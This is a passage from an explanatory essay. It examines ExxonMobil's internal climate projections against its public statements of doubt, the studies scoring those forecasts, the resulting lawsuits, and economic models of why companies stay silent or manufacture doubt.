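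Two months later M. B. Glaser, who managed environmental affairs programmes at Exxon's research company, sent management a longer report, *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* (Glaser, 1982). In the cover letter, Glaser noted that the material had been widely circulated to Exxon managers and told them not to distribute it outside the company, though they could use it as a basis for discussions with outsiders. The report moved the expected doubling of CO2 later, to about 2090, and gave a "best estimate" of 1.3 to 3.1°C for the resulting warming. Preventing this warming would require major reductions in fossil fuel use.

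It also contained a good deal of doubt, stating that there was "currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming". Scientists were unlikely to detect any warming before 1995, or perhaps until 2020 if the models had overestimated the rise. It described serious problems as unlikely until the late 21st century, so it would be "premature" to change how the world used energy. This was a reasonable reading of the science in 1982. Exxon's scientists expected warming and could estimate its range, but had not yet observed it, and their colleagues thought there was time for more research before anyone needed to act.

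### What the company told the public

In 1988 an internal Exxon memo set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the enhanced greenhouse effect. Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, and Supran and colleagues collected statements that the merged company and its leaders made in the following years.

Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's first chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In a 2000 company report, he wrote that scientists did not yet understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions and/or justify drastic measures". The report also raised the possibility of natural causes such as solar activity and volcanoes, and said that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2005 Raymond told a television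 interviewer that the science was "not there" to decide whether people were responsible. In 2007 the company's website still called this "very difficult to determine objectively". In 2013 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said that there were uncertainties about "what the principal drivers of climate change are".

Raymond claimed in 2000 that the science did not allow "reasonable predictions" or justify "drastic measures". The internal papers support the second claim better than the first. Whether drastic measures were justified was partly a judgement about costs, and the 1982 report contains a similar judgement. But Shaw, Cohen and others had been giving their managers reasonable predictions.

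The company's doubts about whether anyone could detect human-caused warming are harder to excuse, because by 2000 scientists had reported detecting it. Supran and colleagues found ten internal reports and one journal article, written between 1979 and 1985, that estimated when the warming would stand out from natural fluctuations. The median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced that scientists had detected a human effect on global temperature. Exxon's researchers had said in the early 1980s that most scientists would wait for such a detection before reaching general agreement. After the announcement, which came close to the estimated date, the company kept telling the public that natural variation made the cause hard to determine.

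In a 1997 speech, Raymond also asked whether the Earth was really warming, and said that some of "today's prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Some scientists had, but only about 14% of the peer-reviewed papers on the question published between 1965 and 1977 predicted cooling. Black had shown Exxon's executives a prediction of warming in 1977.

### Counting the documents

A collection of quotations can mislead because its compiler chooses what to include. When journalists first published Exxon's internal papers in 2015, the company called their allegations "deliberately cherry-picked" and told the public to "read the documents" and "make up your own mind". Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, who recount this response in *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*, did as the company suggested and read the documents.

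*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications, and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements laid out like opinion articles) from *The New York Times*. The internal papers came from public archives, including one set up by ExxonMobil, and nearly all the peer-reviewed work came from the company's own list of its scientists' publications. This approach avoids picking out the most damaging sentences, but it cannot correct for internal papers that never reached an archive.

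The researchers read each document and coded its position on several questions, including whether climate change is real and caused by people. A document could acknowledge this, express doubt, do both, or take no position. Since scientists had good reason to be unsure in the early years, the researchers allowed for doubt they considered reasonable at the time.

On that basis, 80% of the internal papers and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused. Only 12% of the advertorials did so, while 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company contributed to climate science through its scientists' publications but misled the public through its advertising.

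A few debatable classifications can't explain a difference of roughly 70 percentage points. Its meaning is less clear, because interpreting it requires judging which doubts were reasonable in a given year, and because advertisements have a different purpose from scientific papers. Newspaper readers wouldn't expect an oil company to buy space to argue against its own product. But the company could have argued against costly regulation without telling readers that the cause of the warming was in doubt.

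### Scoring the forecasts

In a 2023 study, Supran and colleagues measured how accurate Exxon's own temperature projections had been. They found twelve documents that projected temperatures over time and stated the carbon dioxide levels or other influences they assumed: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. Together these contained 16 projections. The researchers digitized the graphs, fitted a straight line to each projection, and compared its slope with that of the temperatures that followed, usually up to 2019.

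The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Eighteen projections that academic and government scientists published between 1970 and 2007 averaged 0.19°C, give or take 0.03°C. Two of those 18 were also in the Exxon set, but leaving them out made almost no difference.

Large errors can cancel in an average, so the researchers also tested each projection separately. They called a projection consistent with the observations if the uncertainties in the projected and observed slopes could explain the difference between them. Ten of the 16 projections passed. Of the six that failed, two showed too much warming and four too little.

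The researchers reported two success rates, 63% and 83%, because they counted the forecasts in two ways. Two sources from 1985 each gave three projections, for high, middle and low levels of future carbon dioxide. Ten of 16 forecasts passed (63%) if each projection is counted separately, and ten of 12 (83%) if each graph or table is counted as a single forecast with a range.

Both counts are fair, but they measure different things. A forecaster who draws a high line and a low line knows that the world will follow only one path, so counting the other line as a failure penalizes her for showing the range. But a wide enough range will almost always include the outcome, and counting each line separately shows how many were close. The lines from one source also come from the same climate model, so three successes would not be three independent pieces of evidence. Quoting only the 83% would make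 Exxon's scientists look better and strengthen the case against the company, so the researchers deserve credit for giving both figures.

A temperature forecast can also fail because the forecaster misjudged how much coal and oil people would burn, even if she understood the climate. The researchers therefore ran a second test that compared the warming with the change in "forcing", the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap. They calculated the forcing from carbon dioxide as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new concentration to the old one, which gives about 3.7 watts per square metre for a doubling. They then worked out how much warming each projection implied for that amount of forcing. Twelve of the 16 projections (75%) passed this test, as did nine of the 12 sets (also 75%).

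### A skill score by hand

Passing a consistency test is easier for a vague forecast than for a precise one. The researchers therefore also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better a forecast did than a simple baseline. Here the baseline is a forecast of no temperature change at all:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the forecast ÷ typical error of forecasting no change)

A perfect forecast scores 100%, one that does no better than assuming no change scores zero, and one that does worse gets a negative score. The "typical error" is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average of the squared yearly errors.

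If the forecast and the actual warming are both straight lines from the same starting point, both errors grow in proportion to time and the number of years cancels out. This leaves the forecast's error in the rate of warming, divided by the actual rate.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the academic and government models, and gives enough detail to check the score for one famous forecast. In 1988 James Hansen, a NASA scientist, presented three scenarios to the US Congress. The one he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 100% of the actual warming, so Hansen's skill score is about 1 − 0.54, or 46%. The published score is 48%, which is the median across several temperature records.

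Hansen had also assumed that the forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so for the forcing that actually occurred, his model overestimated warming by only about 21%. Its skill was therefore 79%, which matches the published figure. Most of his error came from his assumptions about future emissions and other influences, and much less came from the physics.

Exxon's past projections can be scored the same way. The projection in Glaser's 1982 report scored 82%, so its error was about 18% of the warming that occurred. It still narrowly failed the consistency test, partly because Exxon gave no margin of error. The earliest projection, from 1977, scored minus 22%. It forecast more than twice the warming that occurred, so the executives would have been closer if they had assumed no change. A 1985 publication by Martin Hoffert, an academic, and Brian Flannery,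 an Exxon scientist, scored highest, at 99%.

The 16 projections averaged 67% on both tests. The 12 from models Exxon's scientists built or ran themselves averaged 72% for temperature over time and 75% after adjusting for forcing. The academic and government projections averaged 69% on both.

"No change" is an appropriate baseline for forecasts made in the 1970s. Scientists then thought the world had been cooling for several decades, so extending the trend would have been less accurate than assuming no change. The baseline would be too easy for a forecast made today, since anyone can extend the recent trend. It is also appropriate because Exxon's public statements left open the possibility that burning fossil fuels had caused no significant warming.

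### The size of the private uncertainty

Supran and colleagues calculated an uncertainty of 21% either way from the spread of Exxon's 16 projections, close to the 16% for independent scientists. No Exxon scientist wrote down the 21% figure, which describes how precisely all the projections together fix an average. A single forecast in 1982 was much less certain. Cohen's range of 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, is an uncertainty of 50% either way. The 21% figure therefore needs some care, although it looks damning next to Raymond's statement that reasonable predictions were impossible.

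Cohen's range is perhaps a better measure of what management had heard, and it still contradicts Raymond, because its low end of 1.5°C is well above zero. An executive who read the letter could fairly have told the public that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and that scientists could not yet narrow this range. According to Supran and colleagues, the company's scientists never suggested that human-caused warming would not occur, or that the uncertainties were too great to tell human causes from natural ones.

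In 2015 Tillerson said that "we do not really know" how the climate effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, "because the models simply are not that good". The Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it* (2023) compared this with Exxon's 1982 projection, which implied that the higher level would bring an extra 1.3°C of warming.

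The range in Cohen's letter leads to a similar estimate. Because warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration, going from 450 to 600 is about 42% of a doubling. Applied to Cohen's range, that gives about 1.2°C of eventual extra warming, with a range of 0.6 to 1.9°C. Tillerson was right that nobody knew the exact number, but he was telling people the models could not answer the question when the warming could be estimated to within a factor of three and was expected to exceed half a degree.

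### What accuracy cannot show

A forecast can be right by luck. Hausfather and colleagues describe several models from the 1970s that forecast temperatures well because two errors roughly cancelled. They left out the time the oceans take to warm, so the atmosphere responded at once, which made the models too sensitive. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small.

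More importantly, nobody at Exxon in 1982 could know the temperatures of 2019. If the world had warmed half as much, Cohen's letter would have been just as sincere, and contradicting it in public just as misleading. The skill scores show that Exxon's scientists were as competent as their colleagues elsewhere, but the evidence of what they believed, and how firmly, is in the letters and reports they wrote at the time.

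The dates also complicate the comparison between Exxon's private and public statements. The internal memos with projections stop in 1985, and most of the public statements come from 1997 or later, so the company may have changed its mind in between. Later journal articles fill much of this gap. Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists published their own projections of continued warming in 1994, 1997 and 2003, before and after Raymond's statement. But no document in the study shows what Raymond had read or privately thought, which matters in court because fraud often depends on what a speaker intended.

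Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed publications, so Exxon did not conceal the findings in them. Cohen had urged Exxon to publish its climate research, writing that not doing so would breach the company's "ethical credo on honesty and integrity". Any climate scientist could find out roughly what Exxon knew. Philip Morris, by contrast, kept most of its German laboratory's results on second-hand smoke to itself. But a company can manufacture uncertainty without keeping its findings secret, and a voter who saw an ExxonMobil advertisement in 2004 was unlikely to have read the journal articles.

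Concealment fits one part of the record slightly better. Five studies by Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists between 1982 and 2005 implied that people could emit 251 to 716 billion tonnes of carbon over the rest of this century and still keep warming below 2°C. This wide range contains the more recent estimate of 442 to 651 billion. Such a limit suggests that companies may never be able to sell some of their oil. Supran and colleagues found no sign that ExxonMobil had told investors or customers about it. But some of these studies were public, and investors could have asked outside scientists about the limit, so the silence is weaker evidence than the public denials.

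Outsiders produced four of the 16 projections, and Exxon's scientists only passed them on. Exxon's scientists modelled the other 12 themselves, 11 of them with academic co-authors. Exxon apparently produced only the 1982 projection alone. This undermines the popular idea that the company discovered global warming before anyone else. It does little else to help the company, because executives who received a forecast from their own scientists knew about it, whoever had produced it.

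Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, also had a stake in the outcome. Both had helped as experts in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and Oreskes had been a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that has filed complaints against ExxonMobil. They disclosed this and said that the firm had no part in the study. They also published their code and the numbers they had read off the graphs, so anyone who suspects bias in the skill scores can recalculate them. This makes the 2023 study harder to dismiss for bias than the 2017 one, in which Supran and Oreskes judged the meaning of the texts.

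### ExxonMobil's replies

Exxon gave its most detailed answer in the Massachusetts suit, in which the state's attorney general accuses it of deceiving consumers and investors. Anderson listed passages that the attorney general had left out when quoting Exxon's papers, and some of the omissions are embarrassing.

The attorney general had cited the 1980 forecast to show that Exxon ranked climate change with threats such as "nuclear holocaust or world famine". In the forecast, Shaw and McCall actually reported a workshop's conclusions that the problem was "not as significant to mankind as a nuclear holocaust or world famine" and that society could adapt. A widely quoted 1979 warning that fossil fuels would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050" came from a summer employee's study, and the covering memo mentioned "great uncertainty" in the models. The attorney general had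 also quoted a 1981 memo in which Cohen raised the possibility of catastrophic effects for many people. Anderson pointed out that in the same memo Cohen expected the effects by 2030 to be "well short of catastrophic", which is compatible with catastrophic effects later.

Without these corrections, a reader of the complaint would think Exxon's scientists had been more alarmed than they were. But Anderson also quoted selectively. He included Cohen's remark that the consensus was "not unanimous" and that some scientists had proposed mechanisms that could reduce the warming, and left out the next paragraph, where Cohen explained that his team had tested one of the most serious of these and that the results agreed with the consensus. Most of the other passages the complaint omitted concern the timing of the warming, its effects on society, or whether governments should act yet. They show that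 Exxon's private view in the early 1980s was cautious. The company was still claiming after 2000 that the warming might be natural. The passage that best supports that claim comes from the summer employee's 1979 study, where the employee allowed that solar activity and volcanoes might affect the climate as much as carbon dioxide. Cohen reported the scientific consensus to headquarters three years after that study. The judge refused to dismiss the suit in 2021.

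The company also commissioned a critique of the 2017 study from Kimberly Neuendorf, a Cleveland State University professor who had written a textbook on content analysis. She argued that the study was neither objective nor reliable because Supran and Oreskes had coded the documents themselves, knowing where each came from, after publicly criticising the company. She also objected that they had treated Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil as one speaker. An ExxonMobil vice-president then made the company's case in a published comment on the study.

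The complaint about combining the companies is stronger. Before they merged in 1999, Mobil placed the advertorials and Exxon wrote the internal papers. If two separate companies disagreed about the climate in 1995, that would not show that either was dishonest.

Supran and Oreskes answered the criticisms in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). In an accompanying study, *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), they analysed documents they had not known about earlier. They found that Mobil's own scientists had worked on mainstream climate research while Mobil was running advertisements that challenged it, that Exxon had also expressed doubt in public before the merger, and that the merged company continued to do so. These findings deal with the main objection, about the merger, which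 never applied to Raymond's and Tillerson's statements after 1999. They don't fully answer the complaint about the coding, because that would require people with no view of the company to recode the documents without knowing their source.

Exxon responded to the 2023 study by saying that people who say "Exxon knew" have reached the wrong conclusions. It pointed to a trial it had won in New York.

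### The New York trial

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018, after a three-year investigation. The suit concerned the company's accounting and did not ask the court to decide whether it had lied about climate science. ExxonMobil had told investors that it allowed for future climate regulation by including a "proxy cost" for each tonne of carbon dioxide in its planning. The state alleged that the company often used lower figures internally, making its projects look safer than they were.

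In December 2019, after a trial of about two weeks, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil. He found that the company had used two figures for different purposes, and that the state had not proved any misstatement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. This was a serious defeat for the state, because the New York securities law it relied on, the Martin Act, does not require proof that a company meant to deceive. The state had dropped its two other fraud claims at the end of the trial.

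Ostrager wrote that he was deciding a securities case and that his ruling did not excuse the company from responsibility for its contribution to climate change. He did not rule on the advertorials, Raymond's statements, or whether the company had overstated the uncertainty of the science. The ruling is good evidence that ExxonMobil did not defraud investors about its proxy costs, and it shows that an accusation that seems convincing in the press can fail when a court examines a specific statement. It has little bearing on what the company told the public about the causes of warming.

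### Suncor v. Boulder

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor Energy under state law in 2018. They accuse the companies of misleading the public about climate change and want them to help pay for its local costs. When the 2023 study came out, Patrick Parenteau, an emeritus law professor at Vermont Law and Graduate School, called the analysis "a stick of dynamite" and told Fortune (2023) that it would strengthen such lawsuits.

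The Boulder plaintiffs still have to get to trial. Colorado's highest court allowed their suit to proceed in 2025, and the companies asked the US Supreme Court to block it, as CBS News' *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit* (2026) reports. On October 5, 2026, the justices heard arguments on whether federal law bars the suit. The companies argue that greenhouse gases cross state and national borders, so one state's law cannot govern the harm those gases cause. Boulder replies that states have always been able to hold companies liable for deception and for injuries to their residents.

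The Court can answer that question without deciding what Exxon knew or whether it deceived anyone. A ruling for the companies might keep the evidence from reaching a jury. More than two dozen similar claims could depend on the result, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). After the argument, Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome an open question, and the Court appears not to have ruled by early December. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, so the other eight could split evenly. That would leave the Colorado decision in place without settling the matter for other states. Republicans in Congress have also introduced bills that would protect fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits.

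## Why a company that knows can pass for one that does not

The cases against the cigarette makers and Exxon rest on internal documents, which an overseer seldom has when a decision is due. Without them, the overseer has to judge from what the company chooses to disclose. Economists have modeled how much an overseer can infer from a company's silence, and when a company that knows of a danger can stay silent without revealing that it knows. These models greatly simplify real companies, but they show which facts an overseer needs most.

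### When silence gives a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are in it, and buyers can count them at no cost after the sale. The seller is allowed to be vague but not to lie. If he writes "at least six" on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven, he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

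Suppose every company knows how safe its product is on a scale from 0 to 1, with all scores equally common, and an overseer assumes that each silent company has the average score of all silent companies. At first that average is 0.5, so every company with a higher score gains by publishing it. The companies still silent then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. This process, which economists call "unravelling", continues until only a company with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

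Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may withhold any of them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

If companies behaved like this, an overseer would have little need for internal documents. Grossman argued that when disclosure costs nothing, a law requiring it does more harm than good, because sellers who fear lawsuits will hide important facts among irrelevant ones. He told readers to view this conclusion "with extreme caution", since it fails when disclosure is costly.

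Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* models such a cost, which might come from giving a trade secret to a rival. Suppose publishing costs a company the equivalent of 0.1 on the safety scale. If all companies below some cut-off stay silent, their average score is half the cut-off. A company at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so the cut-off minus 0.1 must equal half the cut-off, which makes the cut-off 0.2. Every company below 0.2 stays silent, even though everyone knows it has the information. A company may therefore have a commercial reason for silence, but the companies that stay silent are still the ones with less safe products.

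Grossman also assumed that buyers know what to ask. He noted that a disclosure law seems to help when a product can go wrong in so many ways that a buyer has no idea which to ask about. He argued that where sellers cannot prove their claims, a warranty can serve the same purpose, because buyers will suspect a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns. A warranty works for a car that stops running, but much less well for a liver disease that appears twenty years later and has several possible causes, since the injured person may never be able to show that the warranty applies.

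The most important assumption in Milgrom's model is that everyone knows the seller is informed. Milgrom acknowledged that the model in effect lets the buyer check the statement "I have reported everything I know". While Philip Morris was running its laboratory in Germany, nobody outside the company could check whether it had reported everything it knew.

### Hiding among the honest

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the company's future earnings. One answer, which Smith derives in the lecture, is that outsiders cannot be sure the managers have the information. Some companies are silent because they know nothing, so a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

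The safety scale can be used to measure how much this lets companies hide. Suppose a product's safety score, v, is still spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the company has learned it with probability q. A company that has not learned its score cannot prove that it hasn't. The overseer gives every silent company the same score, m, which is the true average score of all silent companies. A company that knows its score therefore publishes it if v is above m and stays silent if it is below.

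To find m, count the silent companies. Those that don't know their score make up a share 1 − q of all companies and average 1/2. Among the companies that do know, a fraction m have scores below m, so they add a further share qm, and they average m/2. The average over everyone who is silent is then

m = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qm × m/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qm]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

qm² = (1 − q)(1 − 2m)

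Adding (1 − q)m² to both sides turns this into

m² = (1 − q)(1 − m)²

Now write s for √(1 − q) and take square roots. This gives m = s(1 − m), and so

m = s/(1 + s)

Substituting this value into (1 − q) + qm gives s, the share of all companies that stay silent. Companies that don't know their score make up 1 − q of all companies, which equals s². They are therefore s² ÷ s = s of the silent companies, and the remaining 1 − s know their score and are hiding it.

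With q = 0.75, s is 0.5 and the cut-off is 1/3. Out of 400 companies, 100 don't know their score and stay silent. Of the 300 that do know, the 100 with scores below 1/3 also stay silent. The overseer can't tell which 100 of the 200 silent companies know that their products are relatively dangerous.

| Chance that a company knows (q) | Cut-off for staying silent | Silent companies, as a share of all | Share of silent companies that know | Companies that know and stay silent, as a share of all |
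|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% | 16% |

An overseer who hears "we don't know" should therefore ask how likely it is that a company in this position would know. The claim is honest about 71% of the time if half of such companies would know, but only 20% of the time if 96% would.

Requiring companies to test raises q, the share of companies that know, and makes it harder for a company that knows to pass for one that does not, but only for the hazards that the required test covers. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for anyone heavier. A weak requirement can also increase the number of companies hiding bad news. This happens when q rises from 50%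 to 75%, because more companies have bad news to hide. The number falls only when q rises further.

Companies that hide what they know hurt those that are honestly ignorant. The honest companies' products average 0.5, but the overseer scores them at 0.33 when q is 75% and at 0.17 when it is 96%. These companies would gladly prove their ignorance, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a company doesn't know something. They assume the state can sometimes find out, by compelling testimony under oath and issuing subpoenas backed by criminal penalties. Access to records therefore protects honest companies as well as exposing dishonest ones.

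Outsiders occasionally get a clue that a company knew more than it disclosed. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) points out that investors sometimes learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that things are not quite as bad as feared. If an outside laboratory scores a company's floor sealant at 0.1, and the company promptly produces its own two-year-old test giving a slightly better 0.2, the company knew something during those two years.

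The percentages in the table describe a simplified model and do not estimate how many real companies hide bad news. In the model, a company knows either its exact score or nothing, whereas a real company often has partial evidence, such as a study of rats. The model's managers also care only about what outsiders think of the product today. Real managers may worry about their reputation or lawsuits, and Smith notes that they disclose bad news more often than such models can explain. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that companies can have systematic reasons to reveal unfavourable news if outsiders are unsure how much disclosure costs a company. Fewer silent companies may therefore be hiding something than the formula implies, but the formula still shows why the overseer's estimate of q matters so much.

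### Why a company may prefer not to know

In the worked example, it is random which companies know their score, but real companies choose whether to test, and disclosure rules affect that choice.

Suppose the overseer's score is also what the company earns, and the law makes companies publish every test result. An untested company gets 0.5. A tested one gets its true score, which can be anything from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. So testing gains the company nothing on average, and if the test costs anything, the company does better without it. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test still has some value because the company can adjust its price to what it learns, but the test is always worth less than if the company could keep bad results to itself. They conclude that forced disclosure can leave the public better or worse off, because it reveals more of what companies know but leads them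 to find out less.

If companies may keep test results secret, an overseer who believes every claim of ignorance gives them a reason to test privately and still claim not to know when the results are unfavorable. Suppose the overseer scores all silent companies at 0.5. Half the time, a company that tests in secret will find that its score is above 0.5 and can publish it, for an average gain of 0.25. The other half of the time, it says nothing and still gets 0.5. Its average gain across both cases is 0.125, so it will test if the test costs less than that.

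DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, show that a company that knows can pass for one that does not only if its testing is secret. If outsiders could see which test a seller had taken, they would mark it down for publishing no result. On average the seller would get the same as if it had not tested, so it would avoid any test that cost money. If outsiders cannot see the choice, the seller will test even when it costs money. A rule that made companies announce their tests without requiring any could therefore reduce testing. Secrecy can even lead to extra research. In a model by Henry (2009), described in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023), a company does more research to offset the suspicion that it reports selectively.

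The overseer's expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a test costs 0.12 and gives a usable result three times in four. If the overseer assumes that no company tests, a silent company earns 0.5, and a secret test would add only about 0.09 on average, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't test. If the overseer assumes that every company tests, a silent company earns only 0.33, and testing adds about 0.17, so the company tests and ends up with 0.38 after paying for it. The company is therefore better off when the overseer expects no testing. *Exposure to the unexpected* finds the same pattern in contracts between two parties, where the party that gathers information does best in whichever self-sustaining outcome has it gather least. This may be part of the appeal of an industry custom of not testing, such as the one the US government alleged among cigarette makers.

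A company has a stronger motive to stay ignorant when the overseer makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a regulator lets a product stay on sale unless the evidence puts its safety below 0.4, and must see all test results. An untested product has an expected score of 0.5, so it stays on sale. A test would create a 40% chance of losing the market and no chance of gaining anything, so the company would refuse even a free one. If the company instead bore the burden of proof, and the regulator allowed only products shown to score above 0.6, the untested product would be barred. The company would then want the test, because it would offer a 40% chance of getting the product on sale.

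The argument so far assumes that untested products are as safe as average, which is unlikely if companies have hunches before they test. A company confident of its floor sealant, for example, would have had less reason to skip the animal tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that if companies have such hunches, people should infer that a product is more dangerous than average when its maker chooses not to test it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that when owners know more than buyers before investigating, forcing them to disclose what they find no longer gives the ideal result, and letting them choose whether to disclose can sometimes be better.

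Making companies pay for the harm they cause does not always remove the problem. Polinsky and Shavell find that disclosure rules do not matter under strict liability, in which a company pays whether or not it was careless. Buyers expect full compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and the company wants to know it to set the right price. But this result holds only if every victim collects, and victims of an untested product often cannot collect because of what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance." Under negligence, careful companies pay nothing, so their incentives are the same as with no liability at all.

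A bigger fine for hiding information will not necessarily produce more disclosure, because models of the effect give conflicting results. According to *Damages and Materiality* (2024), Dye showed in 2017 that larger damages for non-disclosure can lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something have less reason to lower their offers to a silent seller, so the seller loses less by staying silent. In the paper's own model, however, raising damages can make a company switch earlier to full candour.

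More testing is not always better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure can lead sellers to gather too much information, because they will pay for a result that raises their price even if it benefits nobody else. He favoured compulsory disclosure for the sellers in his model. A test for liver damage can benefit others, because people can use the result to protect themselves.

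### Making doubt out of true studies

The cigarette makers kept some things quiet, but they also said a great deal, and much of it was true. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled how someone can mislead policymakers using only real studies by honest scientists.

The scientists in the model compare an established option with a new one that is slightly better, though they aren't sure of this at first. Those who think the new option is better try it, report what happened, and revise their beliefs based on one another's results. Policymakers run no studies. They start out sceptical of the new option and listen to some or all of the scientists, as well as to a propagandist who sees all the studies and passes on only those in which the new option happened to do badly.

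Suppose a new treatment works 55% of the time, against 50% for the old one. In studies of ten patients, bad luck alone will produce a success rate below 50% about 26% of the time. With 100 patients, this will happen in about 13% of studies, and with 1,000, in fewer than one in a thousand.

Small studies therefore give a propagandist who shares only genuine results far more unfavourable studies to pass on. If scientists treated 1,000 patients in 100 studies of ten, about 26 of the studies would be unfavourable, and someone who saw only those would count roughly 90 successes among 260 patients, or 35%. Adding ten typical studies straight from the scientists would raise the figure only to about 40%. If the scientists had treated the same 1,000 patients in ten studies of 100, the propagandist would probably have only one or two to pass on, with a success rate of about 47%.

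This works only on people who treat the selected studies as a fair sample. Milgrom considered a salesman who has time to report only a few of his data points. He reports the best ones, and the buyer, who knows how many there are, assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A policymaker who knew that 100 studies existed could reason similarly, and would recognise 26 failures as roughly what luck would produce. Grossman and Milgrom assume an audience that always allows for the speaker's motives, while Weatherall and colleagues assume one that never does. A regulator with a staff of statisticians is probably closer to Milgrom's buyer, and a newspaper reader is probably closer to the policymakers who trust the propagandist. Either can ask how many studies exist and who selected the ones presented.

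Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge the common view that models like theirs provide at best "how-possibly" information. Their model shows that selective sharing could mislead careful people, but not how often it has. The propagandist in their model is also more scrupulous than the Tobacco Institute was about the Japanese study of smokers' wives.

A company can also influence which studies scientists carry out. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), drawing on the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, and some researchers judged them by that. Others wanted to know whether patients lived longer, and a large trial eventually found that some of the drugs increased deaths. A company that funds the researchers who measure heartbeats doesn't have to corrupt them, because they already believe in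 their method and the money lets them do more work with it.

The effect grows if productive researchers are rewarded. Suppose half of the laboratories use each method, and company money lets those that measure heartbeats publish twice as many papers as the others. If new researchers join laboratories in proportion to their papers, two-thirds of the next generation will measure heartbeats, then four-fifths, then eight-ninths. This can happen even if every grant goes to a competent scientist who reports the results truthfully. Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make this worse if the funders also reward productivity, because the researchers the company funded have published the most.

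Selective funding works only if the company can guess which methods will suit it and no large outside funder is paying for the others. The tobacco industry's research council met the first condition more easily than the second, because public money also paid for studies of smokers, and those studies settled the question. An overseer who checks company-funded research only for fraud would miss this bias, and should also ask which questions and methods the company chose not to fund.

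### When misleading people pays

Selecting studies and funding laboratories both cost money, so a company has to decide whether they are worth it. *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018) models an industry that can pay for reports showing that its activity is harmless. The government is "benevolent but populist", meaning it does what would be best for citizens if their beliefs were correct. The citizens don't realise that the industry is misleading them, and in an earlier version of the paper they give its information the same weight as science.

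In a simplified version, the government regulates once citizens think harm is more likely than not, and each industry report halves the odds that citizens give to harm. If scientists put the odds at just under 2 to 1, one report is enough to prevent regulation. At just under 64 to 1, it takes six. Suppose each report costs $1.5 million and regulation would cost the industry $10 million. The industry will then buy up to six reports, because seven would cost more than regulation. Its spending therefore rises to $9 million as the evidence against it grows, then drops to zero once preventing regulation would take a seventh report.

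The industry in *Manufacturing Doubt* also stops campaigning once scientists are sufficiently convinced of the harm. If real companies behave like this, they may campaign hardest when the evidence of harm is already strong, and they may stop simply because spreading doubt is no longer profitable.

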